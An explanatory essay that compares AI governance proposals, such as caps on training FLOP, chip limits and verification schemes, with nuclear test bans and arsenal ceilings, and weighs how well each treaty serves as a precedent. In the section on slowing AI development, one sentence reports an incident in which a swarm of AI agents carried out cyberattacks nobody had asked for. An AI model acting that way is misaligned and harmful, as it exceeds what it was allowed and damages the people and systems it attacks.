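# How AI governance proposals use nuclear test bans and arsenal ceilings as precedents

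## The treaties and the AI limits being compared

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, test, keep or use. Since about 2022, researchers and campaigners who want international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) have looked to nuclear arms control for precedents. They argue that if the United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter rivals, could agree to stop certain nuclear tests and cap certain missiles, governments today could agree to limit the computing power behind the most capable AI systems. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) names military escalation, disinformation, terrorism and large-scale accidents among the risks that might move states to such an agreement.

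### Training runs, FLOP and chips

A modern AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a very large set of numbers. To train it, developers repeatedly feed it text, images or other data, measure the error in its output, and adjust the numbers slightly. The whole process is called a training run, and for the largest models it occupies a data center full of specialized chips for weeks or months. The finished model is a set of computer files, and anyone who has them can copy the model and run it on far fewer chips than training required.

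A FLOP (short for floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size, much as tons of TNT measure the size of an explosion. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report to the government any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros).

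AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations at once. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, has become a common yardstick. It performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format typically used for training. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data.

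Chips and FLOP are connected by simple arithmetic:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

At 40 percent of its top speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, an H100 delivers about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 2.9 million chip-days, such as 29,000 chips for 100 days or 2,900 chips for nearly three years.

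Proposals for AI limits restrict different parts of this equation. A training cap forbids any single training run above a set number of FLOP, but on its own it lets a country own any number of chips. A chip limit restricts how many AI chips a state or company may make, hold, or gather in one place. On its own, it lets a developer train for as long as it likes on the chips it is allowed. Each limit still partly restricts what the other targets. For example, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, running all year at the same 40 percent, would reach only about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so limiting the site's chips also limits how much training it can do in a year.

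A rule can use a FLOP threshold without capping training. Baker imagines an agreement under which certain high-risk training runs would need advance approval from an independent safety auditor, with a high computing threshold as one possible test of which runs qualify. A run above the threshold could still go ahead with the auditor's approval, whereas a cap would prohibit it.

### The treaties

Most of the comparisons draw on two kinds of treaty. A test ban forbids nuclear test explosions, or those of a certain kind or size. An arsenal ceiling limits how many weapons or launchers a state may have. Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that limitation treaties such as New START let states keep producing a weapon but try to restrict the quantity. Nonproliferation treaties, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, are a third kind,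 relevant here mainly because AI governance proposals borrow from their inspections.

The table is current as of December 2026. Here, SALT I means the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed together with a treaty on missile defenses. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships, not nuclear weapons, but writers on AI governance often cite it with the others as an early ceiling on a costly military technology.

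| Treaty and year of signature | Parties | What it limited | The number | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | US, UK and USSR first; now 125 states | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Zero in those places | Yes |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | US, USSR (now Russia) | Size of underground weapon tests | 150 kilotons per test | Yes, since 1990 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | 188 signatories, 179 ratifications | All nuclear explosions | Zero | No |
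| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | US, UK, Japan, France, Italy | Total tonnage of battleships and similar large warships | 525,000 tons each for the US and UK; 315,000 for Japan; 175,000 each for France and Italy | No; ended 1936 |
| SALT I, 1972 | US, USSR | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines | On land, about 1,050 (US) and 1,600 (USSR); in submarines, up to 710 and 950 | No; expired 1977 |
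| INF, 1987 | US, USSR (later Russia) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Zero | No; US withdrew 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | US, USSR (later Russia and three other successor states) | Long-range missiles and bombers, and their warheads | 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules; 1,600 missiles and bombers | No; expired 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | US, Russia | Long-range launchers and deployed warheads | 1,550 warheads; 700 deployed launchers; 800 launchers in all | No; expired February 5, 2026 |

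The two older test bans are the only treaties in the table that still bind anyone. The 1963 ban has no end date, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), and it allows underground testing as long as the debris stays within the testing country's borders. The 1974 treaty limited those underground tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT and roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Article V of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, renews the agreement every five years unless one side gives notice, and neither side appears to have done so.

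The Comprehensive Test Ban has wide support but is not in force, because it takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. The OECD NEA's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists nine that have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. The signature and ratification counts in the table come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which marked the treaty's thirtieth anniversary in September 2026.

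The signatories' monitoring organization operates anyway, and most states behave as if the ban applied. North Korea, which last tested in 2017, is the only country confirmed to have exploded a nuclear device this century. That restraint is now under strain. In October 2025 President Trump announced an order to start testing US nuclear weapons, although the Council on Foreign Relations found eleven months later that no test had followed. In February 2026 the US government accused China of a secret test in 2020. China denied it, and the seismic evidence in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) is too limited to settle the matter.

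New START was the last of the ceilings to expire. Russia suspended its implementation in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the expiry left the two countries with no legally binding limits on deploying strategic weapons. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. China has little reason to accept, because it has a little over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps toward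 limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

The last column of the table shows that no arsenal ceiling between the major powers is still in force, so anyone who cites one today is citing a past agreement. This doesn't prove that test bans endure and ceilings do not. SALT I, START I and New START all had end dates from the start, and their drafters expected later agreements to replace them. Only the INF and naval treaties ended because a party withdrew. A treaty's effects can also outlast it. The world's nuclear stockpile fell from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, credits a string of treaties with helping, though the end of the Cold War surely helped too.

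### The intuitive pairing

The natural way to compare the treaties with AI limits is to match limits on events with limits on events, and limits on stocks with limits on stocks. A nuclear test happens at a particular time and place and has a size in kilotons, so negotiators can ban tests above a given size. A training run also has a beginning, an end and a size, measured in FLOP. On this view, the 150-kiloton threshold of 1974 is a precedent for a cap on the size of training runs.

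Missiles sit in silos and submarines for decades, where the other side can count them. AI chips are also durable, and large collections of them sit in data centers. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads would then be a precedent for a ceiling on chips, measured in H100-equivalents. The naval treaty also fits this pattern fairly well. Its drafters counted tons as well as ships because one large ship can be worth several small ones, and a chip limit would count H100-equivalents for much the same reason. They also capped each new battleship at 35,000 tons, so the treaty limited both the size of individual ships and the total.

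Pairing test bans with training caps, and arsenal ceilings with chip limits, is a hypothesis about how AI proposals use these precedents, and there are reasons to doubt it even before reading the proposals. A nuclear test tries out a device that engineers have already built, whereas a training run creates the model. A state that stops testing keeps the bombs it has, but a developer under a training cap never obtains the larger model, so the cap might be more restrictive than a test ban. Chips are machinery for making and running AI models, and most are in civilian use, so they are closer to the equipment of a nuclear fuel plant than to missiles or warheads.

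Another difference is that a kiloton does the same damage now as in 1974, while the number of FLOP needed for a given AI capability falls every year as training methods improve. Baker therefore wants any computing threshold to be open to revision.

Baker's study also departs from the pairing of nuclear tests with training runs and arsenals with chip stocks. It deals with rules on training, which are rules about events, but proposes to check compliance through the chips. It also draws lessons from test bans, arsenal ceilings and nonproliferation inspections. If other authors mix the categories in the same way, the pairing will describe the proposals less well than it first seems to.

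### Three uses of a precedent

None of these treaties creates a legal obligation about AI. AI governance proposals cite them as precedents, and the strength of a precedent depends on the conclusion it is used to support. The same treaty can support quite different conclusions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that states can build a worldwide monitoring network, provides wording for a total prohibition, and shows how a strict ratification rule can delay a popular treaty for thirty years.

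A precedent serves as a proof of possibility when an author cites it to show that states have agreed to something similar before. Baker considers the objection that governments would refuse to disclose where their data centers are, and replies that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. One real case is enough for this kind of argument, but it must share the feature that made agreement look impossible. Baker sensibly counts a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater one and was still adopted and successful. An argument that meets this standard refutes the claim that states would never agree, but it doesn't show how likely they are to agree now. Baker concedes that governments are probably less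 willing to accept burdensome checks for AI, since they currently give AI security a fairly low priority.

An author who takes a clause, a number or a procedure from a treaty is using it as a template. New START limited launchers in storage as well as launchers ready for use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that this was meant to prevent breakout, a rapid dash to the forbidden capability before others can respond. A chip treaty that counted chips in warehouses as well as chips in data centers would copy that clause. A copied clause can work only if the reason for the original holds in the new setting. It seems to here, because stored chips, like stored launchers, could go into service quickly. Clauses and procedures are easier to reuse than numbers. A 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests does not help anyone decide how many FLOP to allow. A drafter can also take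 a sound clause from an expired treaty, provided that the clause did not cause the treaty to fail.

The third use is as a warning of how an agreement can fail or disappoint. Lamberth and Scharre cite the INF Treaty among agreements that succeeded for a time and then collapsed as technology or politics changed. They also note that before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas only when it was released from projectiles. Germany's first large-scale chlorine attack, at Ypres, used canisters, so it was technically allowed. An AI treaty that defined its limits around one way of training models could leave the same kind of gap.

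Anyone who cites a failed treaty as a warning about AI limits has to identify why it failed and show that the same cause is present, or likely, in the AI case. A treaty's ending does not by itself show that it failed, since SALT I ended on the date set in its text. Someone who cites New START's expiry as an argument against a chip limit would need to say whether the cause was the ceiling itself, the breakdown of relations after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, or the American wish to include China, and then explain why that cause would recur in an agreement about chips.

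## Which treaties AI proposals have cited since 2022

AI proposals published since 2022 only partly follow the intuitive pairing of training caps with test bans and chip limits with arsenal ceilings. Several borrow instead from treaties that stop a weapon from spreading or prohibit it outright, above all the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Its members without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear facilities.

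The works below come from a search and are not a representative sample, so they can show that authors make a certain comparison but not how common it is.

### Chip controls as nonproliferation

In a 2022 report on military AI for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth survey attempts at arms control, from ancient prohibitions to modern agreements, and derive criteria for success from them. The article they adapted from the report in May 2023 also discusses chips at some length.

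Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds when states want a limit and can make it work. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible or destabilizing compared with its military value. They can make it work if the rule is clear, they can comply and verify each other's compliance, and few countries need to take part. Most states have renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the much greater military value of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. This is discouraging for efforts to limit AI, because many militaries expect it to change warfare.

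Simple, total bans usually get better compliance than rules full of conditions, but arsenal ceilings are a partial exception. The superpowers agreed to the SALT and START treaties even though the rules were very complicated. Lamberth and Scharre explain that these treaties needed only two parties and limited what each side built in peacetime, not what it could use in war. A chip limit would also apply in peacetime, but it is less clear whether two parties would be enough, since the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the market for chipmaking equipment.

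The missile treaties are also the source of a design principle in the article. Several of them limited or banned whole classes of missiles, whatever the missiles carried, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. For the same reason, a drone treaty could ban all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones, since nobody can see a drone's software from outside.

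The two authors suggest a nonproliferation regime for AI chips, in which the states that control the supply deny the chips to others. The same principle might have led them to a ceiling instead, since chips are also physical objects. A nonproliferation regime can tolerate some leaks, because a smuggler who gets a few dozen chips past the controls still lacks the thousands needed to train a leading model. Their example is the export controls that the United States imposed in October 2022 on advanced AI chips bound for China.

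Export controls differ from an arsenal ceiling because one side limits the other without accepting a limit itself. New START held the United States and Russia to the same limits, so each got something in return for its restraint. Lamberth and Scharre want the United States to constrain China's production of advanced chips and keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. The history of equal ceilings offers little support for that policy, and successful export controls would not show that China is willing to accept a ceiling.

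Chip controls also weaken as training methods improve. The computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, according to figures in the article. At that rate, a chip limit set just low enough to block a capability would be sixteen times too high after three years. Chip controls are also much less effective once a model exists and its files can spread, as Meta's LLaMA files did when they leaked onto a public message board in 2023.

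Lamberth and Scharre cover failures as well as successes. They list the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and the INF Treaty among agreements that later collapsed. They also describe the old rule that a submarine had to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany at first tried to comply in the First World War, but surfaced submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships.

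The main text of Lamberth and Scharre's paper cites no test ban. They think the present most resembles the period from 1868 to 1938, when the leading military powers met more than fifteen times to discuss industrial-age weapons, with modest results.

### Training caps and their sources

A rule about AI training is of little use unless someone can detect a forbidden run. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Built-in software on the chips used for training would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in memory. Developers would keep records that let them prove to inspectors which training run had produced the snapshot, without handing over their models or data. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly amass a large stock.

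Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If they checked a random 1 percent, they would miss a forbidden run on 1,000 chips only if the sample included none of them, a chance of 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. They would miss a run on 50 chips about 60 percent of the time. Sampling therefore works best against the large runs that a cap is meant to stop.

Shavit's design looks much more like IAEA safeguards than test-ban monitoring. Under safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check that none has gone missing. Shavit's inspectors need access to the chips themselves, whereas seismometers in one country can pick up an underground explosion in another. As in Baker's study, inspectors check a stock to enforce a rule about an event.

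A 2023 draft treaty resembles the test bans in that its main provision is a cap on AI training. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote it with the researcher Akash Wasil, and a revision followed in September 2025. Under the 2023 text, states would prohibit civilian and military AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and would review that threshold at least once a year. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed would reach the lower threshold in about a month, and 290 of them would reach the upper one in 100 days.

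The draft treaty names no arms control agreement, but much of its wording comes from two of them. Its commitment to negotiate in good faith toward the end of an AI arms race adapts Article VI of the NPT, which commits parties to do the same for the nuclear arms race. Its dispute settlement and withdrawal clauses repeat, almost word for word, those in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that bans its parties from developing, testing, possessing or using nuclear weapons. The main change is to the notice period for withdrawal, which the draft cuts from twelve months to six. The right to withdraw when "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests first appeared in an earlier agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

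A weapons prohibition suits Miotti's purpose better than a test ban because his draft forbids states to possess, transfer or use AI systems above the upper threshold, as well as to develop them. A rule on training alone would leave existing models untouched, much as a test ban leaves existing bombs in place. By most estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had already taken about twenty times 10^24 FLOP to train.

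The 2017 treaty is much weaker evidence that an AI cap is possible, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it, and an AI cap would need the states with the most advanced AI. Miotti's draft would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, which avoids the rule that has held up the Comprehensive Test Ban. But if the first two countries to ratify had no large data centers, the treaty would take effect and change very little.

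The draft also has a gap like those in the early poison gas rules. It defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers of large models do most of their training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Under a literal reading, the cap might not count most of the work in a modern training run. A separate clause bans human-level AI however developers produce it, but human-level AI is far harder to measure. The FLOP definition illustrates why Panda (2026), *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter on lessons from nuclear verification, calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)" in a heading.

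In 2024, Wasil, Tom Reed, Jack Miller and Peter Barnett took up enforcement in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, which compares ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers or training runs above an agreed threshold. For each method, the paper gives historical precedents and likely ways to evade it. Some methods, such as satellite imagery, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Others, such as inspections, require its consent, and some rely on special features built into chips.

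The four authors propose catching forbidden training runs partly with methods that need little cooperation, which they call "national technical means." The phrase comes from the US-Soviet agreements of 1972, where it covered satellites and other intelligence systems that one side could use without entering the other's territory. Lamberth and Scharre note that both SALT agreements, which set ceilings on arsenals, relied on such methods.

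### Slowing down instead of capping

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement that combines a training cap with limits on chips and draws on both test bans and arsenal ceilings. It is the clearest case for the intuitive pairing of training caps with test bans and chip limits with arsenal ceilings.

Much of the debate in 2026 has been about slowing AI development rather than capping FLOP or chips. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discussed a verified slowdown. The Council on Foreign Relations reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the company cited the INF Treaty as a case in which the world had built a verification regime, but warned that such regimes took decades to build.

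Anthropic's chief executive then used a quite different precedent. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for showed where this could lead. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
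2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

Amodei cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, as the precedent for the evaluators. It fits that step well because a government can order a company within its borders to admit supervisors. It is less useful for the third step, where no authority can compel either party and each must decide whether to let the other in. Treaties are more relevant there, and Amodei acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify.

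Commentators disagree about how much depends on the third step. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objects that Amodei's November sequel only sparingly mentions international coordination and seems to assume that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants an early pause followed by negotiations, and MIRI's draft is one of the two deals he suggests. Treaty precedents matter a great deal if he is right about the time needed, but if a year or two is enough, the United States could perhaps get that time without a treaty.

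Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

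The first claim is about motive and the second is about means. A treaty can be evidence for either, but rarely for both equally. SALT I shows that two rivals can accept mutual limits while relying on their own intelligence to check compliance, but it is little help in judging whether anyone could audit a training run. IAEA inspections show that states will open civilian facilities to outsiders, though mostly states that had already renounced nuclear weapons.

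Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This supports the idea that restraint has to be mutual, but it is weaker evidence about an AI agreement, because armies on a battlefield usually find out quickly when the enemy breaks a rule, while a secret training run might go unnoticed for months.

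Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) are more concerned with timing. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, they argue that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states and international organizations can design regulations, and that decisions about releasing a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. According to the summary in Arms Control Today, governments, companies and security experts should shape the technology together before today's choices become constraints.

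Test bans and arsenal ceilings are weak precedents for acting early, because the superpowers had set off hundreds of nuclear explosions before they signed the 1963 ban, and SALT I froze arsenals that were already enormous. The bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed are better examples, and Lamberth and Scharre count them among the successes of preemptive regulation. Such bans can be easier to agree on because militaries do not yet depend on the weapon. That advantage is fading for AI, since companies and armed forces already use it widely, but it might still apply to capabilities that nobody has built.

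Other authors appeal to nuclear history as a whole. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) lists nuclear weapons and infectious diseases among the risks that the world has governed before. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the inspectorate that checks the chemical industry for misuse under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their comparison responds to the view that no global risk can be governed, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a training cap and a chip limit.

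The same history can also serve as a warning. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) treats the expiry of New START as a sign that the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to return. Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They start by arguing that the United States, China and other countries are investing so much in AI because it could amplify a state's power. According to Lamberth and Scharre, this kind of value makes states resist limits.

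### How well the pairing holds up

The table covers the works that borrow from a treaty in a way specific enough to classify. Where a work uses a treaty as a warning, the last column gives the failure or difficulty it cites.

| Work | AI limit discussed | Treaties cited or copied | Use made of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamberth and Scharre, 2023 | Chip controls; limits on some military uses | SALT, START, New START, INF, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, NPT, Chemical Weapons Convention | Template; warning (treaties overtaken by technology or politics) |
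| Baker, 2023 | Rules on high-risk training runs, checked through chips | Test bans, arsenal ceilings, nonproliferation inspections | Proof of possibility; template |
| Miotti's draft treaty, 2023 | Training cap, with a ban on possession | None named; wording from the NPT and the 2017 prohibition treaty | Template |
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | Training cap and chip limits | Test bans, arsenal ceilings | Template |
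| Anthropic, June 2026 | Verified slowdown or pause | INF | Proof of possibility; warning (decades to build) |
| Perry World House, 2026 | Cooperative measures where AI meets nuclear weapons | New START, NPT | Warning (expiry; a review conference without consensus) |

Proposals to cap training sometimes cite test bans. MIRI's draft does, and Baker uses them as one of several sources for rules about training. Miotti's draft, which has the plainest cap of all, takes its language from other sources. A FLOP threshold does resemble a kiloton threshold, but a drafter can write a training cap without relying on that resemblance.

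The link between chip limits and arsenal ceilings is no firmer. MIRI's draft makes it, but Lamberth and Scharre, who cite most of the ceilings, use nonproliferation as the precedent for chips. The difference probably comes from the kind of chip limit proposed. A ceiling is the obvious model when two rivals would both accept a numerical limit, while a country that wants to keep chips from its rival will look to nonproliferation.

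Two works in the table, Lamberth and Scharre's article and Miotti's draft, either favor the nonproliferation approach for their main AI limit or draw much of their language from it. Baker uses it alongside the other treaties. None of the works in the table takes the Chemical Weapons Convention as its main model, although a verification plan in War on the Rocks would have a "technical secretariat" compare chip records with chip inventories. That convention uses the term for its inspectorate, but the Comprehensive Test Ban also uses it for its staff, so the term alone does not show where the idea came from.

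The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention appeal as precedents because their inspectors have spent decades trying to stop a small part of an industry's activity while letting the rest continue. Any limit on AI chips would have to do the same, since most of the chips belong to companies that use them for ordinary business. Missiles and nuclear test sites, by contrast, belong to governments and have few civilian uses. But the NPT treats its parties unequally, letting five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the rest renounce them, whereas Miotti's draft would bind every party to the same cap.

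All the works in the table are by American or European authors, which is a serious gap when so many of the proposals depend on China. Chinese scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues. In March 2024 several of them, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed one in Beijing under the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories recalled that scientific and governmental coordination had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War, and they called for governments to register training runs above certain thresholds. They used the Cold War only as very general evidence that coordination is possible, and registration is much milder than a cap.

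China's treaty record might make some precedents more persuasive in Beijing than others. China never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and has never accepted a ceiling on its nuclear arsenal. But it has been a party to the NPT since 1992 and to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997.

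## Test bans as a model for caps on training runs

The closest match between a test ban and a training cap is in Article IV of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

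### Article IV and its precedent

Article IV would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Many of those models are public, so nobody can recall them, but governments could still forbid large modifications. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

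Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the state of the art. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. They chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and because they wanted a buffer against better training methods. They cite START I and the Washington Naval Treaty as precedents for setting a limit below what the parties already have.

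Their precedent for capping the size of an event is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, with its limit of 150 kilotons. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Larger nuclear tests serve to develop more destructive warheads, and larger training runs produce more capable and therefore more hazardous models, so size can stand in for danger.
2. A number leaves less room for dispute than a verbal standard such as "dangerous."
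3. The 1974 treaty made it somewhat harder to develop larger "city buster" warheads, so a cap on FLOP should hold back the development of more capable AI.

Scher and colleagues caution that earlier agreements show a plan can be put into practice but do not guarantee that it will work. But their remark about city busters is a claim about what the treaty achieved, and it can be checked against the historical record.

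### What the 150-kiloton limit achieved

Both governments agreed on what 150 kilotons meant, but disputes over compliance still arose because, for most of the treaty's history, neither could measure the other's tests on site. They estimated the size of an explosion from its seismic waves, and seismic magnitude rises by only about 0.8 when the explosive force rises tenfold. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.8, enough to make a legal test of 100 kilotons look like an illegal one of nearly 180. Seismic waves also travel more efficiently through the rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, than under the American site in Nevada, so formulas calibrated in Nevada overestimated the size of Soviet tests. The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists disagreed.

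FLOP are easier to count than kilotons for an inspector with access to the chips and their records, but a treaty still has to specify what to count. Miotti's draft leaves a gap here, which Scher and colleagues fill. They count operations in the developer's number format or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Their definition of a training run also includes later stages such as fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model to particular tasks. Using one model to write training data for another can take a great deal of computation, but it might not count toward the cap because it changes no model's parameters.

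The 1974 treaty also had no legal force for most of the period in which it mattered. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it in July 1974, and its 150-kiloton limit was to apply from March 31, 1976, but it entered into force only in December 1990. In the meantime both governments said they would observe the limit, and they seem largely to have done so. But because of the delay, they did not exchange the data required by the treaty's protocol. Details of each test site's geology, and of some past explosions there, would have helped settle the argument over Soviet tests. In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its own site, and a new protocol with on-site measurement cleared the way for ratification. By then testing was nearly over, with the last Soviet test taking place seven weeks before the treaty entered into force and the last American one in 1992.

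This history shows that rivals can respect an unratified limit for more than a decade. A cap on FLOP would weaken faster than a cap on explosive yield, however. If training methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a three-year wait for ratification would loosen the cap 27-fold. Advance notice also gives parties an incentive to hurry. The United States carried out several tests far above 150 kilotons in the months before the 1976 deadline. AI developers who saw a cap coming would have the same incentive, and under Article IV they could keep the models they finished in time.

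The evidence that the treaty hindered larger warheads is mixed. The table gives approximate yields for some American warheads from before and after the limit.

| Warhead | Carried by | Entered service | Yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W53 | Titan II missile | 1963 | 9,000 |
| W56 | Minuteman II missile | Mid-1960s | 1,200 |
| W62 | Minuteman III missile | 1970 | 170 |
| W76 | Trident I submarine missile | 1979 | 100 |
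| W78 | Minuteman III missile | 1979 | 335 |
| B83 | Bombers | 1983 | Up to 1,200 |
| W87 | Peacekeeper missile | 1986 | 300 |
| W88 | Trident II submarine missile | 1990 | 475 |

The United States had started to move away from giant missile warheads years before the treaty, mainly because its missiles were becoming more accurate. By a standard formula, a warhead's ability to destroy a hardened target such as a missile silo is proportional to

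Y^(2/3) / d^2

where Y is the yield and d is the typical distance by which the missile misses. Halving the miss distance helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Once a single missile could deliver several accurate warheads, very large ones were mostly a waste of weight.

The treaty also did not stop the United States from building warheads above the limit. Engineers began full development of the B83, W87 and W88 after March 1976, and all three have at least twice the permitted yield. The laboratories tested them at reduced yield and relied on calculation and earlier experience for the rest. The limit probably made radically new high-yield designs riskier, since nobody could test one at full yield. That may be all Scher and colleagues mean when they write that the treaty would "at least somewhat hinder" such work, but so limited an effect is weak support for a cap that is supposed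 to halt a technology.

A training cap would be stricter than the 1974 treaty in one respect. The United States deployed the W88 warhead without testing it at full strength, but a developer under a cap could never obtain the larger model. A cap would also share a weakness of the treaty, which limited explosive force but not missile guidance. As missiles became more accurate, each permitted kiloton became more useful to the military. Better training methods have the same effect on each permitted FLOP, and the gains come much faster.

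### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this improvement. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests and placed all the models on one capability scale. Then they related each model's capability, C, to the FLOP used to train it, F:

C = k log F + b

In this equation, k is the gain from extra computation, b is the quality of the training methods, and the logarithm is natural. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The FLOP needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

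The equation supports using size as a proxy for danger, but only at a given moment. More FLOP means more capability while b stays the same, but as b rises, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model.

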